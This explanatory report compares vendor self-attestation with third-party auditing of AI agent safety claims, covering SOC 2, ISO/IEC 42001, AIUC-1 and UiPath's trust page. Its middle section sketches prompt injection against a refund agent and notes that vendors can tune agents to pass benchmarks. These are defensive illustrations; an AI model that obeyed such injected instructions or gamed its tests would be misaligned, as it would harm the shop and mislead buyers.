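# Independent verification and vendor self-attestation of AI safety claims, and the role of quarterly third-party red-teaming

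## What a safety claim is and who can check it

Companies that sell AI systems tell their customers that the systems are safe, secure and reliable, and customers and regulators must decide how far to believe them. Sometimes they have only the vendor's word. In other cases an accounting firm, a certification company or a hired team of attackers has examined something, though often something narrower than the claim on the vendor's website. Older industries faced the same problem and developed a vocabulary for it, which AI vendors have adopted and use rather loosely.

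A safety claim is a statement that a named AI system has a safety, security or reliability property under stated conditions. Suppose a vendor sells online shops a customer-service agent, a program that can chat with shoppers, look up orders and pay out refunds. The vendor claims on its website, "Our agent never gives a refund it shouldn't."

Nobody could check that sentence. The vendor may sell one edition that only answers questions, for which the sentence is trivially true, and another that moves money. It may also have changed the underlying language model since making the claim. Each shop has its own policy on which refunds the agent "shouldn't" give, and the sentence leaves open whether the shoppers are honest and whether a member of staff approves large payments. Suppose the vendor instead writes that between 1 March and 31 May, version 4.2 of the agent, with access to a shop's order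 records and a refund tool capped at $200, broke the shop's written refund policy in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with ordinary English-speaking shoppers. An outsider with the right access could test that claim and might find it false.

The longer version has the parts that standards writers ask for. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a claim as a true-false statement that sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about that value, for a set duration and under stated conditions. ISO/IEC 17029, an earlier standard for bodies that check claims, published with ISO's sister body, the IEC, adds that a claim should be clearly identifiable and capable of consistent evaluation, and that it can concern one moment or a whole period. The glossary entry *claim* from Serbia's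 standards institute, ISS, uses the same wording as ISO/IEC 17029.

The uncertainty in a safety claim is easy to leave out, and establishing it takes a lot of testing. An agent that fails on average once in every 1,000 conversations has only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. A hundred such conversations support only a claim of "fewer than about 3 in 100" at the same confidence level. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble those the agent will have in the shop, which is a poor assumption once some shoppers are trying to cheat.

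Another gap is that a buyer wants to know what the agent will do next month, while most of the evidence anyone can examine concerns last quarter. This matters much more for software that its vendor changes every few weeks than for a steel beam. *Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO's general vocabulary for checking things against requirements, separates verification, which confirms that a claim about existing events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.

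### First, second and third parties

ISO classifies checks by who performs them. First-party checks come from the provider of the thing being checked, and ISO counts designers, owners, investors and advertisers in this group. Second-party checks come from those with an interest in using it, mainly purchasers but also consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer-protection law. Third-party checks come from those who are independent of the provider and have no interest in using it.

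ISO counts an internal audit as first-party even when an outside consultant carries it out, if the vendor pays for and controls the work. But an auditor whom the vendor picks and pays can still qualify as a third party, because ISO defines independence only as freedom from another organisation's control or authority and treats impartiality (objectivity about the outcome) as a separate matter. Environmental regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat have helped to produce evidence on whether such auditors stay objective.

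Independent verification is a check of a claim by a party that neither built nor sells the system and that has examined the evidence itself. A shop that spends a week attacking the agent in a trial account is doing independent verification, although it is a second party in ISO's terms. A certification firm that only reads the vendor's summary of its own tests is not, because it has not examined the underlying evidence.

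### Declarations, certificates, attestation reports and accreditation

In ISO's scheme, attestation means issuing a statement that an object meets the requirements. This happens only after somebody has tested, inspected or audited the object, somebody has reviewed whether that work was adequate, and somebody has decided that the object meets the requirements. The statement carries no legal guarantee of its own.

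When the supplier issues the statement about itself, ISO calls it a declaration. The entry for *first-party attestation* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, advises against the popular word "self-certification" because readers may think a certification body did the work. AI buyers usually see a looser kind of self-attestation, in which a vendor states that it meets a requirement with no outside check and possibly no review or formal decision.

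Certification is a third party's formal statement that a defined system or organisation meets published criteria. It applies only to the exact product, version, tools and data flows that the audit or test covered, which are called its scope. If a shop bought the edition of the imaginary agent with the refund tool, a certificate for the question-answering edition would not cover it. Outside firms certify companies to ISO standards. ISO itself does not, although many companies call themselves "ISO certified".

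An accreditation body examines a certifier and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. Global ACI, the international organisation that replaced the two older accreditation federations, provides the common framework. Accreditation covers only specific activities, so accreditation to audit factories does not qualify a firm to certify AI agents.

US accountants use the word attestation somewhat differently. In *AT Section 101*, the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, applies it to engagements in which a certified public accountant reports on a subject or assertion that someone else is responsible for. According to MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants, the client first measures itself against the criteria and gives the accountant a written assertion about the result. The accountant, who must be independent of the client, then gathers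 evidence and expresses an opinion. The attestation report thus includes a self-attestation. Unlike a certificate, which records a pass, it gives the reader an opinion to weigh.

### SOC 2

The attestation report software buyers are most likely to see is the SOC 2. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, describes SOC in *System and Organization Controls* as a family of services that accountants provide on other organisations' controls. A control is any rule or mechanism meant to stop something from going wrong, such as the $200 cap on refunds.

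The SOC 2 criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A company need not cover them all. The British IT provider ANS (2025), for example, has published a SOC 2 report that covers only security. A buyer who sees only the SOC 2 logo on a website cannot tell which categories the report covers.

In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether a company's controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness, which means whether the controls worked throughout a period. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, by the American accounting firm Wolf & Company, gives the usual period as 12 months, with a range of six to 18. Suppose the refund vendor has a rule that a supervisor approves every refund above $200. A Type 1 auditor looks at the written rule and the approval screen on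 31 March and finds both in order. A Type 2 auditor picks days from across the year and looks for the approvals, as described in *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice. If the supervisor went on holiday in August and staff shared her password, only the Type 2 auditor would have much chance of noticing.

The table *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) divides a Type 2 report into three parts: a description of the system, management's written assertion that the description is fair and the controls worked, and the auditor's report, which gives an opinion on the assertion and lists the tests and their results. The intended readers are customers, partners and regulators who already know the system well enough to follow the report. According to the same table, when a company relies on a supplier, management may "carve out" that supplier,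 which leaves the supplier's controls outside the examination. This matters for AI because a customer-service agent generally runs on another company's language model, so the model can fall outside the report on the agent.

Even a Type 2 report that covers all five categories is mostly about the vendor's controls. An auditor can issue a clean opinion without testing whether a user can talk the agent into giving a refund.

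The opinion is also only as reliable as the auditor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 (the information-security standard) and sending customers to audit firms that approved the results without proper scrutiny. The allegations are unproven, and Delve disputes them. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company blames standard industry templates for the similarity between reports. The AICPA, without naming a company, says that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, and that it can act against its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state boards. These powers are the accountants' substitute for accreditation, and they work mainly after the fact.

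### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known international AI standard that organisations can be certified against. It covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which it governs its AI work. SAI Assurance's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* describes a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting that applies across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, and certifiers such as BSI advertise their accreditation.

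An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would mean that the refund vendor has, for example, a working procedure for assessing risks before it releases a new version, but not that version 4.2 resists a dishonest shopper. The certifier Bureau Veritas requires clients certified to older management standards to make the same distinction in their advertising. The mark covers the management system and not the products, so a web page that shows products may need an extra statement to make this clear. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard with the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for individual AI systems.

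The certificate is still useful, because a company with no procedure for assessing a new version will probably release bad ones. But the buyer is inferring good behaviour from good management, and the auditor has not tested that inference.

### Agents, prompt injection and red-teaming

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code or issuing refunds. Like a chatbot, an agent can misinform someone, but it can also act on its mistake, for example by issuing a refund that wasn't owed.

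Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in the system's input that gets it to follow the attacker's instructions. This works because a language model receives the shop's rules and the shopper's messages as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell which parts carry authority. A shopper might type that a supervisor has already approved the refund and that the policy check is switched off today. The text can also arrive in an email, delivery note or product review that the agent reads while working, so that the person who benefits never talks to the agent.

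Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or break its rules. For the refund agent, a red team would try the supervisor story, then perhaps the same story in Portuguese, then a forged delivery note, and would build on whatever came closest to working. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, so anyone can run it on last month's version or a competitor's product and compare the scores. But the vendor can run it too, and can tune the agent until it passes without making it any harder to fool in other ways.

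A red team adapts its attacks, so it imitates a real attacker better but measures failure rates less reliably. The result depends on the testers' skill, how many hours they had and how much of the system they could see. One successful attack disproves a claim that the system never fails. A week without success shows only that this team failed in that week. No formula like the one for 3,000 clean conversations can convert that result into a failure rate, because the attacks are not a random sample. Two vendors who both report that attackers succeeded in 2% of attempts may have faced quite different attackers.

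Red-teaming is somewhat difficult to use for certification. ISO defines testing as determining a characteristic of an object according to a procedure, so a certifier who wants to rely on a red team has to write a procedure that sets the categories of attack, a minimum effort and rules for what counts as a failure. The more the certifier fixes in advance, the more the exercise resembles a benchmark. Results also become outdated when the vendor changes the model or adds a tool. ISO uses the term "surveillance" for repeating checks to keep a statement valid, and AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents, calls for outside testing every three months.

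### Speed, cost and conflicts of interest

The case for self-attestation is mostly practical. It is cheap and fast, and the people making the claims know the system best. The refund vendor's engineers have the logs, know which fix they rushed, and can test a new version as soon as they finish it. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, judged that compulsory certification of all AI systems would be impractical because so many products are likely to contain AI. It also reported several commenters' concern that compulsory licensing would favour large established companies over start-ups, which are less able to afford it.

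But the vendor has an obvious conflict of interest. It earns more if buyers believe the claim, and it chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. A vendor that searched hard for failures and found some has more trouble presenting its system as safe than one that never looked. The NTIA wanted AI companies to bear the burden of proving that their systems perform as claimed, throughout each system's life. That does not settle who judges the proof. For some systems, the agency suggested independent certification, which could help buyers choose if it were rigorous enough.

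Outside checking takes staff time and access as well as fees. The vendor's staff spend weeks answering questions, and the outsider needs to see instructions, tools and logs that the vendor may regard as secret. How much access is enough is also an issue for OpenAI's outside assessors after the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Timing is a problem too. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told the NTIA that audits before release are insufficient because they may miss how a system behaves in use. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group wary of licensing, objected that requiring permission first could delay the correction of errors in products already on sale. Both have a point, but the first calls for more checking and the second for less delay. If the refund vendor finds a flaw, its customers want it fixed within a day, and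 after the fix, last month's outside test covers a version that nobody is running.

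## What a vendor's trust page shows

A trust page is a vendor's public web page listing its security and safety measures, certificates and policies. It may be the only evidence a small customer reads before signing up. UiPath, a New York company that sells software robots for repetitive office work and, more recently, AI agents, has a trust page. In March 2026 it also announced an AIUC-1 certificate for its agents, so a reader can compare its trust page with what it publishes about an outside test.

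In early April 2026, UiPath's front trust page, *Trust and Security*, had five compliance logos, a list of frequently asked questions, a link to a live status page, a mailing list and forms for reporting security problems. The detail is on the pages beneath it and in the product documentation.

### Bare statements and links

UiPath states in the 2025 edition of its *Faqs* that it encrypts customer data "in transit and at rest", that its cloud systems no longer accept old versions of TLS (the protocol that protects web traffic), and that it stores users' passwords only in scrambled form. An outsider could check the TLS claim in a few minutes with free tools that connect to a server and list the versions it accepts. Readers have to take the company's word for how it stores data and passwords, because nobody outside UiPath can see this.

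Other statements are too vague to check. In *Security*, UiPath writes that it submits its releases to "independent third-party review at the highest level". It doesn't say who the reviewer is, which releases it means or what the review covers. UiPath may well have a good answer for customers who ask, but the sentence alone has the same problem as the imaginary vendor's promise about refunds.

The links are somewhat better evidence. They lead to UiPath's privacy policy, legal terms and Information Security Exhibit, which set out the company's rules for itself but don't show that staff follow them. The status page reports whether the cloud products are running. UiPath runs the page itself, but customers can compare it with the outages they have experienced.

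The page also links to a bug bounty, which UiPath runs through the company HackerOne and which invites outside hackers to look for vulnerabilities. Outsiders do attack the product through this program, but the priorities UiPath listed in 2025 were taking over Orchestrator (the program that manages its robots), finding exposed servers, discovering passwords and checking against a 2017 list of web-security risks. None involved persuading an AI agent to misuse its tools.

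### Badges

The five logos on the front page are for the AICPA, ISO 27001, GDPR, CCPA and HIPAA. The last three are laws, covering data protection in the EU, privacy in California and health records in the United States. The AICPA logo is backed by an accountant's report and the ISO logo by a certifier, but no outside examiner is named for GDPR or CCPA, so those two logos are self-attestation as far as a reader can tell. HIPAA is less clear. UiPath's documentation lists it among the "attestations" for one of its products, so an outside firm may have examined something.

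The ISO 27001 logo is the easiest to follow up. *Certificate of Registration* (2024), issued by Schellman, the American audit firm that certified UiPath, gives a certificate number, dates, a list of 14 offices and the scope, which is the information-security management system behind the development and support of the UiPath Platform and Cloud. Anyone can ask Schellman to confirm that the certificate is genuine. Under its conditions, the certificate is no guarantee against breaches and depends on a satisfactory audit every year, and Schellman disclaims all warranties.

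This version of the certificate expired on 2 June 2025, so a buyer would now need its successor. It was for the 2022 edition of the standard, but the answers UiPath published in 2025 still cited the 2013 edition. The error is probably harmless, but it shows that a certifier doesn't keep its client's web page up to date.

None of the five logos is about AI. Four weeks after UiPath announced its AIUC-1 certificate, the page didn't show that badge, though a company blog post did. So a missing logo isn't strong evidence that a vendor lacks a certificate, either.

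Readers can check UiPath's AIUC-1 certificate in a public register without relying on UiPath. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) has an entry for AIUC-1, version 1.0, dated 26 February 2026. The Alliance, a non-profit for cloud security, helped develop AIUC-1 but doesn't sell UiPath's software. The entry shows that UiPath is certified, but it doesn't name the products covered or the auditor, or give any results, even though the Alliance describes AIUC-1 as a certificate for "a specific AI system or product".

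### Reports on request

Casual readers can't open the documents that contain the most evidence. UiPath's accountants have examined its cloud offerings for a SOC 2 report, and according to UiPath the report covers security, availability and confidentiality, which leaves out privacy and processing integrity. For agents, the omission of processing integrity matters more than that of privacy, since it is the category closest to whether a system does its job correctly.

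In *Data security and compliance*, UiPath offers customers more detail about its security practices under a non-disclosure agreement. It also refers them to a separate Trust Center, which it says elsewhere holds every certification and security report, including AIUC-1.

Keeping a SOC 2 report confidential is defensible because it describes a company's defences in detail. But a customer who spots a weakness can't warn other customers, and researchers and journalists who aren't customers may not see the report at all.

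According to the same documentation, certificates differ between editions of the product, which a row of logos can't show. UiPath lists nine certifications and attestations for Automation Cloud Dedicated, the edition that isolates each customer, and neither AIUC-1 nor ISO/IEC 42001 is among them.

### What UiPath announced about its agents

The AIUC-1 certification comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also deals in insurance for AI agents. In its press release, UiPath (2026) claimed that the certification "validates that UiPath's AI agents operate safely and securely in real-world business environments". According to the release, the certificate covers Agents, Autopilot and IXP, which extracts information from documents. UiPath also reported that testers put these products through more than 2,000 "enterprise risk scenarios", that Schellman was the auditor,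 and that the evaluations continue every quarter.

This is far more than the trust page offers, and it contains facts that somebody could contradict. Its gaps are also easier to see.

UiPath has given two accounts of who tested its products. In the press release, it attributed the tests to unnamed "third-party evaluators". Similarly, in UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*, the company's security chief, Scott Roberts, said that Schellman audited the policies and safeguards and that "alongside this" outside evaluators and red-teamers attacked the products. But according to the August 2026 version of UiPath's product page *Govern every AI agent, model, and action on one trusted control plane*, Schellman itself "ran" the scenarios. A buyer needs to know which is right, because unless Schellman is responsible for the attacks as well as the audit, the quality of the attacks depends on people UiPath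 hasn't identified.

Customers use Agents to build their own agents, which UiPath advertises can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or others, or on a model the customer hosts. The announcement doesn't specify which agents the testers attacked, which model those agents ran on or which tools they could use. It also doesn't give a version number, although UiPath promises cloud customers "the fastest updates". An insurer that builds a claims-handling agent on the platform therefore can't tell how similar its agent is to what was certified.

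The register's entry dates from February, so at least one further quarterly evaluation was due by August. UiPath's August product page uses the phrase "re-tested every quarter" several times but gives no date or result for any round. In one place, it applies the phrase to a list that includes ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services. This is misleading at least for ISO certificates, since Schellman's ISO 27001 certificate calls for annual audits. Even under AIUC-1, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, only the red-teaming is quarterly, and operational, legal and technical controls are reviewed annually.

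The most obvious omission is how often the agents failed. A count of scenarios gives only the size of the test. Failure rates do seem to exist. *What is AIUC-1*, by ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that sought the certificate itself, describes "quantified pass/fail rates" for each category of risk. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, adds that certified companies receive an audit report containing the evaluation results. A vendor has good reason to keep the text of a successful attack private until it has fixed the flaw, but much less reason to withhold the failure rate for each category, which wouldn't help anyone repeat the attack.

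Intercom, which makes Fin, and Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, announced their certificates with about as little detail as UiPath did.

| | UiPath | Intercom | Fieldguide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product named | IXP, Agents, Autopilot | Fin | Field Agents |
| Test scenarios | More than 2,000 | More than 1,000 | "Thousands" |
| Auditor named | Schellman | None | Schellman |
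| Repeat testing | Quarterly | Quarterly | At least quarterly |
| Version tested | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Failure rates and findings | Not given | Not given | Not given |

UiPath and Intercom both call themselves founding technical contributors to AIUC-1. Companies commonly help write the standards for their own industry, and they know the products best, but buyers should be aware that these two helped write the standard they are assessed against. Avani Desai, the chief executive of the auditor Schellman, appears in press releases from both UiPath and Fieldguide. In Fieldguide's, she said the company had been through "some of the most rigorous technical testing we've seen". Readers can't do much with an auditor's praise in its client's publicity unless they can see the test results.

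### How much other vendors publish

The AI Agent Index, by researchers at Cambridge, MIT, Harvard and other institutions, is the best survey of what agent developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Seven researchers filled in the entries from documentation, websites, demos, published papers and governance documents, and a second person reviewed each one. They ran no tests of their own. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only 23% replied in any form, and four of the 30 had substantive comments.

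Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents and could document it for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's capabilities and risks) written for the agent and not just for the underlying model, while nine had published results on capability benchmarks.

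Certificates were much more common than results. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard such as SOC 2 or ISO. The gap was widest among agents sold to businesses, where the researchers found nothing public for 66% of the safety-related entries, against 44% for chat agents. They said makers of business software define safety mainly as compliance and data security. One of their case studies, HubSpot's Breeze Agents, has a trust centre, a SOC 2 report and a penetration test by an outside firm, but HubSpot published neither the test's method nor its results.

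UiPath was not among the 30 agents listed on the AI Agent Index's site, so the survey doesn't show how it compares. The researchers also left out agents built for a single field, which excludes many customer-service products. They recorded only what companies published, so a company that tests thoroughly and keeps the results private gets the same blank as one that never tests. This limits what the survey can show about how safe the agents are, but it matters less to a buyer, who has the same public information and can't tell those two companies apart either.

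### When the page is false

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, which helps deter vendors from making up claims. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general-purpose writing. The FTC said the company had developed the underlying model only for academic writing. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable support. In January 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over its claim that an AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had passed off reviews by people connected to the company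 as independent.

Both companies had made specific, testable claims. A claim like "all customer data is encrypted at rest" can be tested in a way that "built with security" can't, so the law may, awkwardly, make vague claims legally safer for vendors. A vendor selling to the US government faces an additional risk if it reports a false security score.

Delve, a compliance start-up accused of fabricating audit evidence, also faces allegations about its customers' trust pages. The anonymous whistleblower DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that these customers "mislead the public" by publishing security measures they had never put in place. According to Inc., the whistleblower claimed that Delve's software generated the pages from pre-written text that was the same for every company, while Delve advertised that AI tailored it to each one.

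According to FindArticles' *Delve Accused Of Fake Compliance Misleading Clients*, Delve replied that it is an automation platform that gathers evidence, and that licensed auditors give the final opinions. It also said that customers may choose any auditor and that its templates are starting points they must adapt. The whistleblower responded that Delve had not fully answered questions about the accuracy of the trust pages.

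Nobody has proved that any customer clicked "accept" on a list of controls it didn't have. If one did, the page would still be that company's statement to the public, whoever wrote the text. The FTC's test doesn't consider intent, so "our compliance software filled it in" would be a poor defence.

IANS warned that companies relying on a vendor's certifications may also face liability and regulatory exposure if those certifications turn out to be flawed. A clinic that gave patient records to a vendor because of a flawed SOC 2 report would have to explain its decision to its own regulator. Its claim against the vendor would depend largely on the contract, and software contracts often state that the signed documents are the whole agreement, which can exclude promises made on a website. The clinic would recover little from a certifier that had disclaimed all warranties, as Schellman does on its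 ISO 27001 certificate. A cautious buyer therefore copies the statements it cares about into the contract and requires the vendor to keep its certificate valid and share the results of each quarter's tests.

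## AIUC-1: what auditors accept as policy, technical implementation and operational process

A buyer who persuades a vendor to share its AIUC-1 report still has to work out what evidence the auditor required to pass each item. This is easier to learn than the result of any one audit, because AIUC publishes its requirements. In July 2026 AIUC submitted a copy to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system and was consulting on how financial institutions should adopt AI. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the 15 July 2026 release, which has 51 active requirements in six domains.

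| Domain | Active requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent cross-customer data exposure (A005) |
| B. Security | 10 | Detect adversarial input (B002) |
| C. Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs (C003) |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls (D003) |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Assign accountability (E004) |
| F. Society | 2 | Prevent catastrophic misuse (F002) |

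Two more numbers, E007 and E014, are vacant because AIUC merged those requirements into others in early 2026. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by the AI security company Mindgard, AIUC reviews the standard every quarter, so buyers should check which release a certificate refers to. UiPath's February certificate is for version 1.0.

Under each requirement, AIUC lists what a vendor "should" do and what it "may" do. AIUC's online registry marks evidence as mandatory or supplemental. The July document omits those marks, but its "may" items appear to be the supplemental ones. For instance, human approval of sensitive tool use is a "may" under D003, and elsewhere in the submission AIUC calls it a supplemental control that a vendor can select.

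Some whole requirements are optional too. In an appendix that matches AIUC-1 to the FSB's recommended practices, AIUC describes three as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), letting users pause or stop the agent (C009) and running a quality management system (E013). It seems to treat risk monitoring (C008) and transparency documents (E017) the same way. Two vendors can therefore hold the same certificate when only one has people reviewing risky outputs. A shop that lets an agent pay out money would probably care more about C007 than about most of the mandatory requirements, and would have to ask whether the vendor had selected it.

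### From scoping to certificate

Joe Sigman, a manager at the audit firm Schellman, described the usual path to certification in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). It starts with choosing which agents to assess, typically those that have the most freedom to act, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most damage if they fail. AIUC's staff then gather the vendor's policies, technical documents and test procedures, look for gaps and help the vendor close them, for example by updating policies or building safeguards. Next, AIUC attacks the system with its own tests, which cover prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, invented answers and harmful outputs. The auditor examines the evidence after these tests and decides whether the agent conforms. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

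Sigman estimated that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. Fin's glossary gives four to ten weeks, and a certificate life of 12 months if the vendor keeps up the quarterly testing.

If a vendor introduces a control in week three to close a gap, the control has perhaps a month's track record when the auditor arrives, whereas a SOC 2 Type 2 report usually covers a year. A first AIUC-1 audit can show that such a control exists and has worked a few times, but evidence of its operating effectiveness will be limited until the vendor's renewal audit.

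AIUC's July text does not use documented policy, technical implementation and operational process as headings. In the closest official match, the Cloud Security Alliance sorts the controls under annual review into legal, technical and operational. Many requirements call for more than one kind of evidence.

### Documented policy

For the input data policy (A001), an auditor asks for the vendor's written terms on whether it trains models on customers' data, how long it keeps the data and what rights customers have over it. Aguardic, a software company, lists the documents as terms of service, data processing agreements and privacy policies, and counts A001 among 26 controls that it says cannot be automated. The vendor also provides written plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly hallucinations (E001 to E003). Each plan names a person in charge and sets out whom to tell and what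 to do first.

Such documents prove that the vendor has made a decision and told somebody about it. A customer can copy a statement like "we never train on your data" into a contract, and the FTC can act if the statement is false.

Writing a policy is much easier than following it, and vendors can now buy policies ready-made. Drata (2026), a compliance-software company, offers templates for all six AIUC-1 domains, which it mapped to the standard together with AIUC. Templates are a sensible start for a small company, whose lawyer would probably use one anyway. But because they are available, an auditor can learn very little about a company from a well-drafted policy.

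AIUC is stricter about enforcement for some policies than for others. Under A001, the vendor should also have technical controls that enforce its retention periods, for example by deleting data automatically. Under A002, the equivalent requirement for the agent's outputs, AIUC lists such controls only as something the vendor "may" have. A vendor could apparently promise customers that they can opt out of having outputs stored and pass A002 without showing that the opt-out works.

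For the acceptable-use policy (E010), by contrast, AIUC asks for much more than the text, so an auditor can't assess it by reading the policy alone. The vendor should forbid misuse such as jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions), and it should also run tools that detect violations and alert the users who commit them. The written ban won't stop a shopper who intends to cheat, but it gives the vendor grounds for closing the account.

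### Requirements that a document can satisfy

In the two Society requirements, AIUC asks vendors to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks (F001) and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (F002). Each requirement lists only one item as a "should", which is test results from the developer of the foundation model (the general-purpose model the agent runs on), and lists the vendor's own filters as a "may".

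For a refund agent this is reasonable, because its vendor can't measure whether a model could help somebody make nerve gas and the model's developer can. But the auditor is then passing on the developer's self-attestation, because AIUC doesn't ask for an outside check of the developer's tests. The results also describe the model without the vendor's instructions and tools. AIUC told the FSB that an assessment limited to the foundation model can't establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. This matters most for F001 and agents that write and run code, since their tools could turn a model's advice about an attack into an actual attack.

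Two requirements under Data and privacy have a similar gap, and it is harder to justify. A007 calls for "safeguards and technical controls" to prevent the agent's output from infringing copyrights and trademarks, but its only "should" is to document the protections that the model's developer provides. One of AIUC's examples is an indemnification clause, which covers the cost of infringement but doesn't prevent it. A004 is about stopping AI systems from leaking confidential information, but its only "should" is to give users guidance on what not to type in, while detecting proprietary information in the output is a "may".

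Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, has written about compliance certificates since before SOC 2. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he also advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind the Safety and Society domains, because there "documentation alone can satisfy the requirement". The July text supports his claim about Society. His claim about Safety holds for some requirements, such as the vendor's list of its own risks (C001), but three of the 12 Safety requirements call for outside testers every quarter and several others call for working filters.

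### Technical implementation

Technical implementation is evidence that a control is built into the system. Chris Roe, a partner at Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, said that buyers ask AI vendors questions that "policies alone cannot settle". Sensiba (2026) describes the auditor's job as reviewing production code, configuration and logs. For customer isolation (A005), that could mean checking how the database separates clients' records. For input filtering (B005), it could mean checking that a moderation tool screens inputs before they reach the model, and which categories the vendor has set it to block.

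How conclusive this is depends on the control. When the control is ordinary software, such as a line of code that rejects any refund above $200, a competent reader can be nearly certain what it will do. When the control is a filter that uses a model to recognise abusive messages, the configuration shows that the filter is on and what its threshold is, but only testing shows how many abusive messages get past it.

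An auditor who checks only the $200 limit can still reach the wrong conclusion. The agent may have another tool, say for store credit, that has no limit. The audited edition may run different code from a customer's edition. And on a platform where customers build their own agents, the customer may set the limit. AIUC has an optional control for this last problem (E017.3), a document that divides security duties between the platform and the company deploying the agent.

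Auditors may also differ in how deeply they examine controls. BSI calls its AIUC-1 work an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which sounds closer to a management-system audit than to Sensiba's review of code. Both descriptions are marketing, so the audits may be more alike than they suggest. A buyer could still ask whether the auditor inspected the configuration itself or read a document about it.

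### Operational process

Under E004, the vendor lists the changes to its agent that need formal approval, names a person accountable for each and keeps a record of each approval with supporting evidence. The list should include choosing a model, materially changing the agent's standing instructions and adding or removing guardrails. Under B007, the vendor reviews at least quarterly who can access the system and who can alter it. An auditor asks for the tickets, sign-offs and review records to check whether people followed the procedures, at least on the occasions the records cover.

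Other controls depend on access reviews. If a former contractor can still log in and raise the refund limit from $200 to $20,000, the limit works only if the contractor chooses not to change it. But a manager who approves a list of 300 names in two minutes leaves the same record as one who checks every name.

Approval thresholds have a similar problem. AIUC gives a 10% change in evaluation results as an example of a change that needs approval. If a small edit to the refund agent's instructions lowers the share of test conversations it handles correctly from 99.9% to 95%, the score drops by only about 5%, but the agent fails in 50 conversations out of 1,000 instead of one. The 10% is an example, and a vendor can set a stricter rule, preferably one based on failures.

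If the model's developer updates the model without changing its name, the change never reaches the vendor's approver, and the vendor has no decision to record. AIUC told the FSB that a change to the underlying model or its version should prompt a reassessment of whatever it affects. E004 covers the vendor's own choice of model, and updates the vendor doesn't choose are left mostly to monitoring and the quarterly tests.

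All of this evidence comes from records the vendor keeps about itself. Under E015, the vendor "should" log the agent's activity and store the logs with access controls, but only "may" make the logs tamper-evident so that an auditor could spot deleted or reordered entries. The whistleblower's unproven accusations against Delve were about fabricated compliance evidence, and logs are some of the most important evidence for an AI agent.

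### An unauthorised refund

To show how the kinds of evidence fit together, AIUC gave the FSB a hypothetical case in which an agent attempts a refund it has no authority to make, or calls the wrong payment tool. The aim is to let the agent use only approved tools, within the limits set for its identity and task. The case applies to the imaginary shop with the $200 refund tool.

Someone first has to define "unauthorised" in writing. AIUC's illustration assumes this has been done. C001 calls for the vendor to list risks with severity levels, and wrongful refunds belong on that list. The shop has its own policy, for example that customers can return goods within 30 days and that a supervisor approves anything above $200. An auditor can confirm that both documents exist and are current, but the documents don't show whether the agent follows them.

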